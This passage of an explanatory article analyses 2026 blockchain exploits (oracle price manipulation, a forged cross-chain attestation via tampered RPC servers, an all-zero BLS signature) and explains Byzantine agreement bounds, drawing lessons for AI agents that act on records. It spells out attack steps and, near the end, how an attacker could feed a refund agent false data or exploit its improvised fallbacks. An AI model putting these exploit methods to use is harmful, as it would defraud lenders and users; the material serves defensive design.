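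According to Blockaid's *73% Quarantined*, the pool had a check that rejected any price more than 10% away from the previous one. But Reflector published the false price twice in a row, at 00:15 and 00:20. The attacker borrowed after the second update, when the check compared one false price with another and found no difference. The contract valued the attacker's USTRY, worth about $158,500, at about $16 million and lent roughly $10.2 million against it.

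Agreement among the oracle's operators didn't help, because their nodes all fetched the same five-dollar trade. More than half of Reflector's nodes must sign a price before it enters the ledger, according to its description at the Stellar Community Fund. Code4rena (2025), a company that runs code-review contests, reports that each node fetches the trades for itself.

Reflector said afterwards that it had "quoted correct prices", but that it was impossible to quote adequate ones for a market with a single market maker and almost no trading. That statement, reported in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *YieldBlox lending pool drained of $10.2 million*, is accurate. BlockSec's *YieldBlox DAO Incident on Stellar* (2026) blames the pool's operators for choosing that market as their price source.

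The underlying lending software, Blend, had gone through a $125,000 review contest a year earlier that included formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code. Reviewers were asked to look for any way to withdraw funds without enough collateral. Rekt points out that the collateral check worked as intended during the attack. It compared the loan with the collateral at the reported price, and nobody had asked the reviewers to examine where that price came from.

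### A share price that anyone could raise

A month before YieldBlox, on 20 January 2026, an attacker used flash loans against Makina, which manages investment funds on the blockchain. One of its tokens, DUSD, is a share in such a fund. The share price is the value of the fund's assets divided by the number of shares. A trading pool exchanged DUSD for USDC, a token worth a dollar, at a rate that followed the share price. Makina's contracts valued some of the assets by reading balances in pools on Curve, a blockchain exchange, and anyone could trigger a new valuation.

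CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* sets out the steps, all of which took place in one transaction:

1. The attacker took flash loans of $280 million.
2. The attacker put $100 million into the DUSD pool and used another $10 million to buy 9.2 million DUSD, at a share price of $1.01.
3. The remaining $170 million went into the Curve pools that the valuation read.
4. The attacker triggered a new valuation. One of the fund's holdings appeared to grow from about $3 million to $19 million, and the share price rose to $1.33.
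5. The attacker sold the DUSD for $12.8 million, took the other money back out and reversed the trades on Curve.

The attacker repeated this until they had drained the DUSD pool of its roughly $5.1 million in USDC. Makina's users lost about $4.1 million, though QuillAudits' *Makina's $4M Hack* (2026) reports that Makina had recovered more than $3.65 million by 26 January. Makina had been audited six times. Rekt's *MAKINA* (2026) found that the scope document for a review by the security firm Cantina had explicitly excluded losses from this kind of price manipulation.

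### A true record of the wrong thing

In all three attacks, the contract read a genuine record and calculated correctly from it, but the record was a poor measure of what the collateral or the shares were worth. Someone had paid $106.74 per token for a small amount of USTRY, and the Curve pools did hold the balances that Makina's contracts read.

A lender can overvalue collateral even when nobody has manipulated the price. In the pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000,000, the price is $1,000 per token, but someone who sold another 1,000 tokens would receive only $500,000, because the price falls as they sell. A lender needs to know what the collateral would fetch if it had to be sold. The YieldBlox contract valued about 153,000 tokens based on the sale of a twentieth of a token.

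The records' second defect was that the attacker could change them. Unlike the shop's payment database, a market price can be changed by anyone who trades, so its reliability as evidence depends on how much it costs to move. Moving USTRY's price that night cost almost nothing, so the price was no better as evidence than the borrower's own word.

A loan officer who saw that a Treasury-backed token had risen a hundredfold in five minutes would probably have stopped, and a language model might have too. An implausible price can be a good reason to wait, even though plausibility is a bad reason to release money, as the newsroom's vending machine showed.

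### How often it happens

The blockchain analysis company TRM Labs counted 32 price-manipulation attacks in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year. Its report *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) puts them at about one in eight hacks, up from one in 17 in 2022, though their share of the money stolen has stayed flat. The count also depends on how attacks that combine several methods are classified. In April 2026, an attacker took about $285 million from the Drift exchange partly by inventing a token with a fake price history, but TRM Labs attributes that loss mainly to the deception of people who held signing keys.

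The largest attack in 2026 that TRM Labs classes as price manipulation was on Tectonic, a lending protocol on the Cronos blockchain. On 30 August, someone raised the price of Tectonic's token, TONIC, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes and borrowed an estimated $75 million, which was 245 times the value of all TONIC trades in the previous week.

Tectonic had taken one precaution by lending only 20% of TONIC's reported value. At that ratio, by the formula above, an attacker who buys tokens in a constant-product pool and borrows against them must raise the price more than 25-fold to profit. A hundredfold rise returns twice the outlay. A low lending ratio makes an attack more expensive, but TONIC's market was so thin that an attacker could still afford one.

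People limited the damage by overriding the ledger. Cronos has at most 100 validators, the operators who approve new blocks. They halted the chain within minutes, then restored it to its state before the attack, which cancelled about $68.7 million of the theft. About $6 million had already moved to Ethereum, where the Cronos validators had no power. Stellar's validators had earlier frozen about $7.3 million by refusing transactions from the YieldBlox attacker's accounts. These rescues are welcome, but a rollback also erases every honest transaction made after the point to which the chain is restored. The rescues also show that a few dozen people can change state that contracts treat as final.

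### Averaging over time

The best-known defence is to use an average price over a period instead of the latest one. The market contract keeps a running total, *C*, to which it adds the price multiplied by the number of seconds for which that price held. Park and colleagues give the average between times *t*₀ and *t*₁ as:

(*C*₁ − *C*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

This stops the simple flash-loan attack, because a price that the attacker raises and lowers within one transaction lasts zero seconds and adds nothing to the total.

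An attacker can still hold the price up for longer. Suppose the contract averages the price over 30 minutes and the attacker controls it for 12 seconds, the time between two Ethereum blocks. To double the average, the attacker has to multiply the price by 151 for those 12 seconds. In the example pool this takes $11.3 million instead of $414,000, and the attacker loses $10.4 million of it if arbitrageurs respond first in the next block. But arbitrageurs may not get that chance, because Park and colleagues cite research showing that manipulators can reduce the cost by colluding with miners, who on some blockchains decide which transactions come next.

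Park and colleagues blame an averaging period that was too short for the attack on the lender Inverse Finance in April 2022. But a long period makes the price out of date, which an attacker can exploit without manipulating anything. Suppose the token's price halves, from $1,000 to $500, and stays there. Five minutes later, the 30-minute average is still $917. Anyone can buy a token for $500, deposit it, borrow $611 and never repay the loan. This remains profitable until 15 minutes after the drop, when the average reaches $750.

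Some designs delay the price instead, so that the contract uses the price from, say, an hour ago. Unlike an average, a delay gives the operators time to notice a false price and stop it before the contract acts on it. If nobody is watching, the false price does the same harm an hour later. And if the token's price really halves to $500, the contract goes on lending $667 against it for the full hour.

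### Limits, floors and more markets

The YieldBlox attack would have failed if the pool had limited how far a new price could move from an older one, such as the median of the past day. If the pool compared each price only with the last accepted one, an attacker in an empty market could still raise the price by just under 10% every five minutes and reach a hundredfold increase in a little over four hours. That is slow enough for someone to notice, but only if they are monitoring the price. A limit can also block a real crash. If the price really halves, the contract rejects the true figure and either keeps using the old one or stops working when lenders most need it.

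Halborn recommends requiring minimum trading volume and liquidity. A contract that refuses to lend when there is no trading would have blocked the YieldBlox loan. But volume is easy to fake, since an attacker can pass the same tokens back and forth between two accounts. Measuring how much money is available to trade near the current price is better, because faking that means putting real money where others can take it. Either rule shuts out tokens with small markets, including legitimate ones, and lets a lone market maker close the lending pool by leaving.

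If a contract uses the median price from several independent markets, an attacker has to move the price in more than half of them. This works well for ether or bitcoin, but the tokens most open to manipulation tend to trade in only one or two places. Park and colleagues note that companies running price feeds have little interest in minor coins. Mango's attacker also bought on more than one platform.

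Another weakness of a median is that it always produces a number, however much the sources disagree. Park and colleagues propose a method that can return no price. It uses each market's recent history to estimate a range that probably contains the true price. If there are *K* markets and an attacker may control up to *β* of them, the method keeps only the prices that fall within at least *K* − *β* of the ranges. On data from the Inverse Finance attack, the markets disagreed so much that no price qualified, which is a useful warning. The method's guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than *β* markets, and designers still have to decide what the contract should do without a price.

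A cap on total borrowing against each token limits losses even when the contract's price is wrong. Like the transfer limit that Lobstar Wilde lacked, it works however the attacker got past the other checks. It can restrict large honest borrowers, but Tectonic doesn't seem to have had any borrowing against TONIC. In all of August, its users had posted only about $26,000 worth of the token as collateral. A cap of $100,000 would have inconvenienced almost nobody and kept the loss to about a thousandth of what it was.

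### Resisting manipulation and keeping up with a crash

For new loans, a contract can avoid much of the conflict between using the current price and using the average by taking whichever is lower. An attacker who pushes the price up gains nothing, because the average stays low. Borrowing against a token that has just crashed gains nothing either, because the current price is low. After a genuine rise, honest borrowers must wait for the average to catch up before they can borrow the full amount, but this is a minor drawback.

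The same trick doesn't work for loans that already exist. When the collateral loses too much value, the contract must sell it before its value falls below the debt. Suppose a borrower owes $600 against one token worth $1,000, and the 150% rule requires a sale once the price drops below $900. The price then falls by $30 a minute for 20 minutes, to $400. A contract that uses the current price starts selling after about three minutes, at $900, and recovers the whole debt. With a 30-minute average, it starts after 14 minutes, at $576, and loses $24. With a one-hour delay, it starts after more than an hour, at $400, and loses $200.

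Using the current price is best for lenders in that crash. But it also lets an attacker briefly push the price down with a flash loan, force the sale of collateral behind sound loans, and buy the collateral cheaply.

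## How can a verifier be shown a state that does not exist?

In the attacks on Mango, YieldBlox and Makina, the contracts read records of real events. On 18 April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from a contract that acted on an event that never happened. They did it without finding a flaw in the contract's code or stealing a signing key.

### A bridge between two ledgers

The contract belonged to KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its holders have deposited to earn rewards. Holders can use rsETH on blockchains other than Ethereum through a bridge, which locks rsETH in a contract on Ethereum and creates the same number of tokens on the other chain. When a holder destroys tokens there, the contract releases the same number of locked rsETH. It held about 156,900 rsETH at the time of the theft.

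The contract can read only its own blockchain's ledger, so it can't check whether anyone has destroyed tokens on another chain. KelpDAO used LayerZero, a system for passing messages between blockchains, to get this information. In LayerZero, a verifier outside both blockchains, called a decentralized verifier network (DVN), watches the first one and signs an attestation that a given event took place there. Each application's owner chooses which verifiers must attest before the contract on the second chain acts. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, run by LayerZero Labs, the company behind the system.

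This verifier got its information about the other blockchain by querying RPC servers, which keep a copy of it. LayerZero Labs ran some of these servers and used an outside provider for others. The contract relied on the verifier, which in turn relied on the servers.

### The theft, step by step

LayerZero Labs (2026) published a detailed incident report with contributions from the security firms CrowdStrike and Mandiant, which both attribute the theft to North Korea. It gives this sequence:

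1. On 6 March, the attackers tricked a LayerZero Labs developer into downloading a malicious code project. Through it they took control of the developer's computer and copied the keys to sessions in which the developer was already logged in.
2. From 30 March, they used those keys to explore the company's cloud systems. Between 16 and 18 April, they altered the running software on two of the servers that the verifier queried.
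3. The altered servers gave false answers to the verifier and correct answers to the company's monitoring tools.
4. At 16:30 UTC on 18 April, the attackers flooded the outside provider's servers with traffic until they stopped responding. The verifier switched automatically to the servers that still worked, which were the two altered ones.
5. At 17:35, the attackers collected 116,500 rsETH. The verifier had attested to a message from another blockchain that nobody had sent, and the contract on Ethereum released the tokens.

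The message supposedly came from Unichain, a smaller blockchain. *The KelpDAO Observation-Layer Exploit* (2026), by Hypernative, which sells blockchain monitoring, reports that other providers' servers showed no such message and that only about 49 rsETH existed on Unichain at the time.

Most of the protections worked as designed but did not stop the forgery from being signed. The signing keys stayed safe. LayerZero Labs required two of its three signers to agree, and according to Hypernative, two signed the forgery. Their agreement gave no protection because the signing service could read only from the altered servers. The verifier also waited for a set number of later blocks before signing, in case the other chain reversed the transaction, but the altered servers could report a forged event as fully confirmed. LayerZero Labs acknowledges that its signing service "assumed its RPC layer was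 honest", which made those servers the trust root.

The monitoring failed because it tested only the answers that the servers gave to the monitoring tools. To detect this attack, the company would have had to record the answers the verifier received and compare them with an independent source. The company is now developing a system that raises an alert when the verifier's view of a blockchain differs from other observers' views.

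The switch in step 4 is an ordinary reliability feature that keeps messages moving when a provider has an outage. But it also meant that the verifier relied on less evidence when some sources were unavailable. If it had failed closed, transfers would have stopped until the outside servers came back. That would have been inconvenient, but a system that does without unavailable sources lets attackers choose which sources it uses, because they can often knock a server offline even if they can't break into it.

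Once the contract had released the tokens, Ethereum's ledger correctly showed that the attackers owned them. According to OpenZeppelin, another security firm, the attackers deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave, a large lending platform, and borrowed $190 million worth of ether against it. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) puts the estimated bad debt at between $124 million and $230 million. The balance that Aave's contracts checked was real, but the ether that was supposed to back it belonged to other people. Checking the balance could not reveal that it came from a false attestation on another system.

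### One verifier or two

LayerZero describes KelpDAO's setting as 1-of-1, meaning that the attestation of one required verifier is enough. In a 2-of-2 setting, the contract rejects a message unless both required verifiers attest to it. An owner can also name optional verifiers and require a minimum number of them to agree.

A second verifier with its own servers would have found no message on Unichain and would not have attested. The attackers would have had to deceive both verifiers at the same time. However, with two required verifiers, either one can hold up every transfer by going offline, and the application has to pay both.

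A second verifier that read the same two servers would have signed as well. Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of altering any given server. If two verifiers each depend on a different server, and altering one doesn't make it easier to alter the other, the chance of deceiving both is 1 in 10,000. If they depend on the same server, the chance is still 1 in 100. An agent can't tell from two companies' signed attestations whether the companies rent their servers from the same provider. YieldBlox had the same problem, since all of its oracle's nodes fetched the same five-dollar trade.

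Verifiers that don't share servers can still fail together if they run the same flawed software or give the same contractor access. LayerZero Labs now requires its own verifier to consult several sources that differ in provider, hosting and location. It is also writing a second version of the verifier's program and plans to require both versions to attest. This should help if one program has a flaw or an attacker tampers with it, but it will help less if another employee is deceived and has access to both. The company advises that applications require at least two verifiers, and an earlier post suggests that application owners consider running one themselves.

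A limit on transfers would have reduced the loss without a second verifier. According to Hypernative, the forged transfer was 327 times larger than any the contract had previously received. A daily limit of ten times the previous largest transfer would have let through about 3,600 rsETH, worth roughly $9 million. KelpDAO noticed the theft and paused its contracts within the hour, so the loss would probably have stopped at that amount. The drawback is that the occasional large holder would have to spread a withdrawal over several days.

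Hypernative also recommends blocking any transfer larger than the number of tokens on the chain it comes from. This would have exposed a transfer of 116,500 tokens from a chain that had 49. But the contract on Ethereum can't read the other chain's token count itself. If it got the count from the same verifier, the altered servers could have supplied a false one. A transfer limit is more robust because it needs no outside data.

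### Who chose the setting

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed KelpDAO. It said that KelpDAO had chosen a single verifier despite recommendations to use several, and that the LayerZero protocol had "functioned exactly as intended".

KelpDAO replied that it had followed LayerZero's documentation. According to the cryptocurrency news site Unchained, KelpDAO said that the two teams had been in contact since January 2024 and that LayerZero had never given it a specific warning. In May, KelpDAO published screenshots that it said showed a LayerZero employee approving the setting. yyctrader reports in *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* that KelpDAO also cited data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active application contracts used a single verifier. Another 45% used two, and about 5% used three or more.

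LayerZero then said that KelpDAO had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded" to one, and repeated in its incident report that KelpDAO had changed a 2-of-2 setting to 1-of-1. OpenZeppelin says the setting was chosen at deployment and never revisited. According to Unchained, an independent researcher known as Banteg could not prove which setting KelpDAO had started with, but said that LayerZero's default was the same single-verifier setting the company had criticised. LayerZero disputes this, saying that nearly all its defaults use several verifiers and that templates with only one use a dummy verifier, so that developers have to choose their own before launch.

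Even if LayerZero is right about the history, it shares the responsibility. KelpDAO's choice let one false attestation release the money, but the attestation was false because of a break-in at LayerZero Labs. LayerZero Labs could also have refused to sign, because each application's setting is on the ledger. Since the theft, its verifier has read that setting before signing and refused if the application requires no other verifier. KelpDAO's choice is more understandable because it was common, as its figure of 47% shows, but being common did not make it safer.

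On 8 May, LayerZero (2026) conceded that it had "made a mistake" by letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and said it hadn't monitored what the verifier was securing. By then KelpDAO had announced that it was moving to a competitor, Chainlink. By 10 July, LayerZero had raised the default in version 2 of its system to at least three verifiers on all but about 0.5% of the routes between blockchains, according to LayerZero's *Ongoing Security Updates 7/10* (2026). It had postponed the update for version 1, where the default software supported only a 2-of-2 setting, until 4 August. Owners can still override the default and rely on one verifier, as long as it isn't the one run by LayerZero Labs.

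KelpDAO says the verifier signed two more forged messages, worth over $100 million, and that the contract would have paid out on them without KelpDAO's pause. As with the attack on Tectonic, people limited the damage by overriding a system that was following its rules.

### An empty signature

The attack on Bonzo Lend, a lending platform on the Hedera blockchain, was much simpler. Bonzo Lend took some prices from an oracle service called Supra. A committee signs each Supra price, and a contract on the ledger checks the signature before accepting the price. On 11 July 2026, the contract accepted a price with no real signature.

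Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* reports that the attacker deposited 250 SAUCE tokens, worth a little over $3 in total, at 00:39 UTC. Twelve minutes later, the attacker submitted a price for SAUCE that was about a trillion times too high. Eight seconds after that, the attacker borrowed millions of dollars in other currencies against the deposit. The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $9.05 million. A second person borrowed about $1 million more but promised to return it.

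The signature consisted entirely of zeros. The attacker also named a committee that didn't exist, and when the contract looked up that committee's public key, it got zeros instead of an error, as QuillAudits' *Bonzo Finance $9.05M Oracle Verifier Zero-Signature Exploit (Explained)* (2026) explains. Supra used a type of signature called BLS, for which the check is an equation:

*e*(*S*, *G*) = *e*(*H*, *K*)

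Here *S* is the signature, *G* is a fixed public value, *H* is a number computed from the message and *K* is the signer's public key. The function *e* returns 1 if either input is zero. With a genuine key, only the holder of the matching private key can produce an *S* that makes the two sides equal. But if *S* and *K* are both zero, the equation becomes 1 = 1 whatever the message contains, so the contract would have accepted any price even though it did the arithmetic correctly.

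The remedy is to reject an unknown committee or an all-zero key before doing the calculation. Supra has since fixed its contract. A limit on price movements would also have blocked a trillionfold jump, though not a series of small steps.

### Correct numbers used wrongly

A contract can also receive a genuine number and misinterpret it. In February 2026, the lending platform Moonwell changed how it priced cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase that represents deposited ether. The dollar price should come from multiplying two numbers:

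dollars per cbETH = (ether per cbETH) × (dollars per ether)

One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, and an ether was worth a little under $2,000, so the correct price of cbETH was about $2,200. The new configuration left out the dollar price of ether, so Moonwell's contracts treated 1.12 as the price of cbETH in dollars.

Suppose a borrower owed $1,000 against one cbETH. At the true price the loan was sound, but at the reported price of $1.12 it appeared to have almost no collateral. Lending contracts let anyone repay part of such a loan in exchange for collateral of about the same reported value, so a stranger could take a token worth $2,200 for about a dollar. The borrower would lose the token and have no reason to repay the remaining $999, so the lenders would lose that money. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million in debts of this kind, although nobody had lied or broken into anything.

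Aave's mistake in March 2026 came from a safety feature. Aave accepts wstETH, another token that represents deposited ether and slowly gains value relative to ether as rewards accumulate. To stop anyone from inflating its price, Aave caps how fast that value can rise. It calculates the cap from a past value and the time since that value was recorded. An update moved the recorded date forward, but another safety limit kept the recorded value from rising enough to match. This put the cap below the token's true value, so Aave priced wstETH about 2.85% too low.

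That was enough to harm people who had borrowed close to their limit. Suppose the contract allows collateral to be sold once the debt exceeds 95% of the collateral's value. A borrower who owes $930 against $1,000 of wstETH is safe, because the limit is $950. If the contract values the same collateral at $971.50, the limit falls to about $923 and the contract allows the sale. Aave's contracts forced sales of roughly $26 million of collateral this way, although the loans were sound. The cap would have helped against an attacker like the one who inflated Makina's share price, but here it caused the forced sales.

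### Which failures an AI agent would share

The failures behind these losses happened at different points between the actual state and the payment. The source can be wrong or easy to manipulate. The data can change on its way from the source to the verifier. The check can accept evidence that it should reject. The rule that uses the result can lead to the wrong conclusion even when the data is correct.

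| Case | What broke | What the contract acted on | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| YieldBlox | Source | A tiny trade at about $107 per token | The token was worth about $1.05 |
| KelpDAO | Path | An attested message releasing 116,500 rsETH | Nobody had sent it from Unichain |
| Bonzo Lend | Check | A price about a trillion times too high, with an empty signature | The token was worth about a cent and a half |
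| Moonwell | Rule | A price of about $1 | The token was worth about $2,200 |
| Aave, March 2026 | Rule | A price 2.85% too low | The loans were sound |

Some cases involve more than one fault. KelpDAO's path failed first, but its rule also required only one attestation and set no limit on the amount. The path can also fail without a break-in at a company. Stake DAO's *Votemarket Incident Disclosure* (2026) describes an attacker who apparently used a flaw in an auxiliary contract to feed false block data to an oracle, and took about $175,000.

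An AI agent that reads state through its own tools can be misled by a failure anywhere between the record and the model. When the refund agent looks up order 81, its query may pass through a connector program, a stored copy of the database and another company's service before any text reaches the model. Someone who controls one of these can show the agent a $120 charge that never happened. They can still show auditors the true record, because the agent usually queries under its own login, which makes its queries easy to tell apart. If the false row looks genuine, the model cannot correct the error by reasoning. A second reading helps only if it takes a different route, such as asking the card company directly.

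Agents may be even more likely than LayerZero's verifier to fall back on a worse source, because a language model trying to finish a task may improvise a fallback, while LayerZero's engineers had designed the switch between servers in advance. If the payment database doesn't respond, an agent handling a refund might accept last week's export or a screenshot from the customer. A fraudster would then only have to make the database slow. An action gate should therefore specify which sources it accepts and block the refund when they are unavailable.

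The check can fail for an agent much as it did for Bonzo Lend. Suppose a gate compares the approver named in a refund request with the approver on file. If the order doesn't exist and the lookup returns a blank, a request that also leaves the name blank will match. The test service that ran no tests and reported success had a similar fault. Programmers can prevent this by making the gate confirm that the order, the approver and the approval exist before comparing anything.

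Moonwell's mistake is also easy to make in a shop. Many payment systems store amounts in cents, so a charge of $120 appears as 12000. A gate that reads this as dollars would allow a refund of up to $12,000 on the order. A language model might flag $12,000 as an odd price for a jacket, but it would be much less likely to flag an error of 2.85%. The shop could catch both errors by running a new rule on past orders and comparing its decisions with the correct ones before the rule controls any money.

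## What do the theorems on Byzantine agreement guarantee?

A shop that doesn't want to rely on one reading of its payment database can consult several verifiers, but some may be broken or controlled by an attacker. Computer scientists have proved how many faulty verifiers a group can contain and still settle on one answer. Their theorems cover the worst kind of failure, the Byzantine fault, in which a verifier may behave in any way, including giving different false answers to different recipients.

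*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) poses the problem for computers that each read a sensor and must act on the same value. The readings differ slightly even when everything works, so the computers exchange them and take an average. A faulty computer can send different readings to different computers, which then compute different averages.

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold this as a story about an army in which some of the generals may be traitors. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

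1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

The first condition is agreement, and the second is a form of validity, which ties the group's answer to the inputs of its loyal members or to an outside test. If every member has a value to contribute, the group runs the procedure once per member, with that member as commander, and all the loyal members end up with the same list of values.

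### One liar among three

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, Ruth and Sam, and one of the three may be a traitor. Messages carry no signatures. Ruth receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Sam tells her that his order was "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both of them to attack, and Sam is lying. Ruth must then attack, because of the second condition.
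- The commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, and Sam is telling the truth.

Ruth receives the same messages in both cases, so she must attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, Sam has an order to retreat and a report from Ruth that she was ordered to attack. By the same reasoning, he must obey his own order, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have then acted differently, which breaks the first condition.

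Pease and colleagues proved that no procedure works for three parties when one is a traitor, even with unlimited rounds of messages, because the traitor can keep the story consistent. Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement, where the lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, is just as hard as exact agreement.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some method let six generals cope with two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the method would succeed, which contradicts the result for three. The same argument rules out every group of 3*f* or fewer, where *f* is the number of traitors it has to tolerate. A group of *n* members therefore needs:

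*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

A note on Pease and colleagues' paper recalls that people had generally assumed three computers were enough to tolerate one fault.

Four generals are enough to reach agreement when one of them is a traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, and each tells the other two what it was. Each lieutenant then has three versions of the order and follows the majority, or retreats if there isn't one. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, the other two each have two true versions and one false one, so they both follow the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay their orders accurately, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

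With more traitors, the lieutenants must also relay what other lieutenants reported hearing, so the number of messages grows quickly. The method of Lamport and colleagues takes 156 messages to settle one order among seven generals with up to two traitors, and 3,609 among ten generals with up to three.

### What signatures change

If messages carry signatures, Sam can't invent an order that the commander never gave. A treacherous commander can still sign both "attack" and "retreat", but when Ruth and Sam compare orders, they both see the same two signed orders and follow the same default, such as retreating.

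The commander can still cheat in one way, by sending a signed order to Ruth alone in the last round, when she has no time to pass it on. Dolev and Strong prevented this in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* (1983). Under their rule, explained on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a member accepts an order in round *k* only if *k* different members have signed it, starting with the commander. An order that arrives in the last round, round *f* + 1, must therefore carry *f* + 1 signatures, at least one of them from a loyal member who has already sent the order to everyone.

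With this rule, one sender can broadcast a value in *f* + 1 rounds to a group with any number of faulty members. The theorem assumes that nobody can forge a loyal member's signature and that every message arrives within a known time.

That result covers only broadcasts from a single sender. Verifiers usually each have their own reading, and the group must adopt the honest members' reading whenever those members all have the same one. Suppose three of six verifiers report that a customer paid for order 81, and the other three report that the customer didn't. If the first three are honest, the answer must be yes, and if the other three are, it must be no. Signatures can't distinguish these cases, because they prove only who made each report. This task therefore needs an honest majority, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, even with signatures.

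An agent that reads the result later also needs a majority of the members to be honest. Decentralized Thoughts points out that the Dolev–Strong protocol fails for such outsiders once half the members are faulty. The protocol depends on when each signed order arrived, and a member can't prove the arrival time to someone who wasn't taking part. Most smart contracts and AI agents are outsiders, since they only read what the verifiers have signed.

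### The price in rounds and messages

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, proved that no deterministic method that tolerates *f* faulty members can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds. This limit holds even if messages are signed and faulty members only fail to pass them on. With one possible traitor, a single round is too few because the commander can tell two lieutenants different things and they have no chance to compare what they heard. A group of 100 that must tolerate 33 faults needs 34 rounds in the worst case.

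Members can reach agreement in fewer rounds on average by making some choices at random. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes a protocol for groups with an honest majority that takes ten rounds on average, regardless of the group's size. The average rises to 16 if the attacker can choose which members to corrupt while the protocol is running.

The number of messages has a lower limit too. Dolev and Reischuk (1982), in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*, proved that in the worst case, even with signatures, the honest members must send at least as many messages as the larger of these two numbers:

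(*n* − 1)/2 and (1 + *f*/2)²

The second number arises because an attacker can isolate a member who hears from only a few others. If no more than *f*/2 members send that member anything, the attacker can corrupt all of them and stop them from sending. The isolated member then has no information and may decide differently from the rest. To prevent this, at least 1 + *f*/2 members must each be able to get messages from at least 1 + *f*/2 honest members, and multiplying these two minimums gives the second number. Without signatures, the honest members must send at least *n*(*f* + 1)/4 messages.

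With signatures, the lower bound for seven verifiers with two possible faults is only four messages. It rises to about 306 for 100 verifiers with 33 possible faults, and about 28,000 for 1,000 with 333. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) shows that the bound also grows quadratically for every validity requirement that the group couldn't meet by always giving the same fixed answer.

### A network without deadlines

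The results so far assume a known limit on how long a message can take, so a member who misses the deadline must be faulty. The internet has no such limit. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without such a limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one member might crash. This is true even when no member lies and no messages are lost, because the other members can't tell a crashed member from a slow one.

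The first of the proof's two steps shows that at least one set of starting positions leaves the outcome open. Each member starts out in favour of yes or no. Suppose these starting positions alone always settled the outcome. All the possible sets of positions can be arranged in a line, so that each differs from the next in one member's position. Somewhere along the line the outcome must change from no to yes. But if the member whose position differs at that point crashes immediately, the others can't tell the two cases apart and must reach the same decision in both, which contradicts the assumption.

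The second step shows that the order of message delivery can keep the outcome undecided. Whichever message is due next, some order delivers it and still leaves the outcome undecided. The protocol can therefore run forever without deciding, even though every message is eventually delivered.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a group will finish, but the group can still guarantee that it never reaches conflicting decisions. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of work by Nancy Lynch and collaborators, describes a common compromise called partial synchrony, which assumes that delays eventually become bounded and puts agreement and validity ahead of finishing. Until then the group may stall, like an action gate that fails closed, but its honest members never decide differently.

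The alternative is to let members make random choices. Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues (2001), in *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols*, prefer this because time limits are hard to justify if an attacker may control the network. Their protocol could in theory run forever, but only with negligible probability. A lone refund agent can simply refuse the refund when time runs out, because it doesn't have to make sure that anyone else refuses too.

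Without deadlines, groups must also be larger, even with signatures. If *f* members may never answer, the group can't wait for more than *n* − *f* replies. The missing members may be honest but slow, while *f* of those who replied are lying. Honest replies outnumber false ones only if *n* − *f* is greater than 2*f*, which again means *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

| Task | Signatures | Limit on delays | Members needed | With two possible faults |
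|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member informs the rest | No | Yes | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |
| One member informs the rest | Yes | Yes | *f* + 2 (with fewer, at most one honest member is left) | 4 |
| Adopt the honest members' reading if they all have the same one | Yes | Yes | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Adopt the honest members' reading if they all have the same one | Yes | No | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |

### What counts as a valid answer

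Agreement alone is easy, because a group can reach it by refusing every refund. A useful protocol must also meet one of several validity requirements.

The traditional validity requirement is unanimity, which means that if all honest members have the same input, the group must adopt it. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) shows the weakness of this requirement with a group that has to agree on a room's temperature. If the honest thermometers read 20.1, 20.2 and 20.3 degrees, the inputs differ, so the requirement doesn't apply and the group may settle on a dishonest member's 45 degrees. Yes-or-no questions don't have this problem, because if the honest members are split, each answer has the support of at least one of them.

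For measurements, a more sensible requirement is that the result lie between the lowest and highest honest inputs. This requirement would be meaningless in an election, where candidate 2 is not a compromise between candidates 1 and 3.

It might seem better to insist that the group choose a value that some honest member actually reported. With many possible values, no protocol can guarantee this. Goren, Moses and Spiegelman (2020), in *Probabilistic Indistinguishability and the Quality of Validity in Byzantine Agreement*, worked out the best achievable odds for randomised protocols in a network without deadlines. If a group of *n* is designed to tolerate *f* faults and *a* members are actually faulty, the guaranteed probability of choosing a genuine input can't be higher than:

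1 − *a*/(*n* − *f*)

For seven members designed to tolerate two faults, with two actually faulty, that is 60%.

Cachin and colleagues introduced external validity, under which the agreed value must pass a test that every member can compute. For the refund on order 81, the test could apply the same conditions on the charge and Alice's approval as an action gate would. The group could then never agree to a refund that fails the test, but a faulty member could still propose any refund that passes. *Partial Synchrony for Free?* (2024) describes unanimity and external validity as arguably the two most widely used requirements.

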